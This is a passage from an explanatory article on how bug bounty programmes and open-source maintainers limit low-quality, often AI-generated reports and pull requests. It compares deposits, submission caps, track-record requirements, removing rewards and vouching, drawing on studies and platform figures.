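Researchers now have to do some checking on each possible flaw, so searching is less worthwhile. They search for less time and some give up, so a strict minimum means the organisation loses real reports as well as false ones. Researchers whose findings are already accurate enough carry on as before.

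A cap on the number of reports can also make checking worthwhile. If our researcher may send only 12, sending the first 12 unchecked would earn three bounties on average. Checking 16 of the 24 first would let them discard about 12 false reports and send the rest, including all six real flaws. They will check if the three extra bounties are worth more than the time checking takes.

Laszka and colleagues also propose rewarding researchers directly for accuracy. Researchers who can check their findings easily would then check more of them than others would, whereas under a fixed minimum everyone must meet the same standard of accuracy. They are sceptical of Schechter's earlier proposal to make testers pay the cost of processing their reports, because it would deter many people from reporting. A refundable deposit would deter fewer. If the deposit is $5 and three in four findings are false, checking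 a finding saves $3.75 on average, so a researcher would check any finding that takes less than $3.75 worth of time to check.

HackerOne said that invalid reports fell from 54% of submissions to around 25% after it introduced minimum scores and rate limits. If so, a programme that used to receive about 12 invalid reports for every 10 valid ones now received three or four. HackerOne had a commercial interest in this result because it was selling the service. It also made both changes together, so we can't tell which one helped more. The percentages don't show how many valid reports the changes kept out. The changes date from around 2015, when a convincing false report still took some effort to write.

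### The reasons maintainers gave

Maintainers need to know whether a change is good, and a track record only describes its author. Raskin and colleagues read the discussions under the pull requests flagged as slop to find out what maintainers objected to. The most common objections are below, and some pull requests had more than one.

| Maintainer's reason | Pull requests | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
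| None given | 439 | – |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | How the author worked |
| Changes made no sense | 122 | The change |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | How the author worked |
| Changes had no value | 92 | The change |
| Ignored the contribution guidelines | 88 | How the author worked |
| Author's profile | 82 | The author |
| Duplicated another pull request | 76 | The change |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | The change |
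| Didn't fix the problem | 64 | The change |

The study's abstract says most of these pull requests got no explanation, but 439 is only about a quarter of the total. Two projects, Hugging Face's transformers and the Python tool click, accounted for 339 of them.

Maintainers who cited the author's profile usually had noticed signs such as a new account opening several pull requests in a short time. The transformers project also used a program that flagged accounts for being new. An honest beginner can easily fit that description. Only 4.1% of authors protested, which could mean maintainers were nearly always right or that beginners left without arguing. Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that maintainers may have mistaken inexperienced people's work for AI output.

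Judging the change rather than its sender would be fairer, as Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026) argues. But slop pull requests look ordinary before anyone reads the code. Half change no more than two files, which matches a sample from before AI coding tools, and two-thirds link to a problem that somebody had already reported. Maintainers therefore still have to read the code, which is the work they were trying to avoid.

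Pipeline Mag reports that since October 28 GitHub has let maintainers exempt people from pull request limits if their accounts are old enough or if they have had enough pull requests merged in that repository. A spammer can meet the age requirement by opening an account and waiting, but has to do some acceptable work to meet the merge requirement.

### Compared with removing the reward

*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined the rules on AI-made contributions at 67 open-source projects and communities. Forty mainly allowed these contributions under conditions such as disclosing the use of AI and taking responsibility for the result. Fourteen mainly excluded them, and 13 relied on their ordinary quality standards.

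The study identifies 12 strategies in these rules. One is to limit the number of submissions awaiting review. The Jaeger project, which makes a tool for tracing faults in large software systems, restricts how many pull requests a new contributor can have open and puts any others on hold or closes them. Removing the reward, as curl did, is one of the least common strategies. None of the 12 requires a deposit. Yang and colleagues read the policies but didn't test them, and they chose well-known projects with written rules of this kind, so their counts show what maintainers have been willing to try.

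Most projects don't offer rewards, so they can't remove them to reduce reports. At Stenberg's talk, someone from a project that had never offered a bounty described a 600% rise in AI-generated security reports and asked what to do instead. Stenberg replied that there were many ways to limit reports, but all of them made reporting harder.

| Measure | Cost to an honest newcomer | How to get around it | Review time saved |
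|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Money lost on rejection, and the trouble of paying | Difficult, because a new account needs a new deposit | A lot, if it stops people submitting |
| Limit per account | Almost none for someone with one proposal | Open more accounts, or take turns with colleagues | Some, but little if most people send only one |
| Minimum track record | High, because they have to earn a record elsewhere | Build or borrow a good record, or start again where newcomers get trial reports | A lot, because reviewers never see the excluded work |
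| No reward | Lost pay, but they can still submit | Seek credit or payment from somebody else | Depends on how many people came for the money |

A submission limit is a sensible first step for a volunteer project because it doesn't affect a newcomer with one fix to offer. If the project still can't keep up, it has to choose between requiring a deposit and requiring a track record from contributors it doesn't know. Yang and colleagues advise adding stricter controls gradually, since each one also discourages some honest contributors.

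The calendar project could let newcomers either put down a $5 deposit each time until it accepts their first repair, or find an existing contributor to vouch for them. Yang and colleagues describe a system called Vouch that already lets projects require vouching. Spammers would then gain nothing by opening new accounts, and a newcomer without $5 to spare could still get in by persuading one contributor to look at their work.
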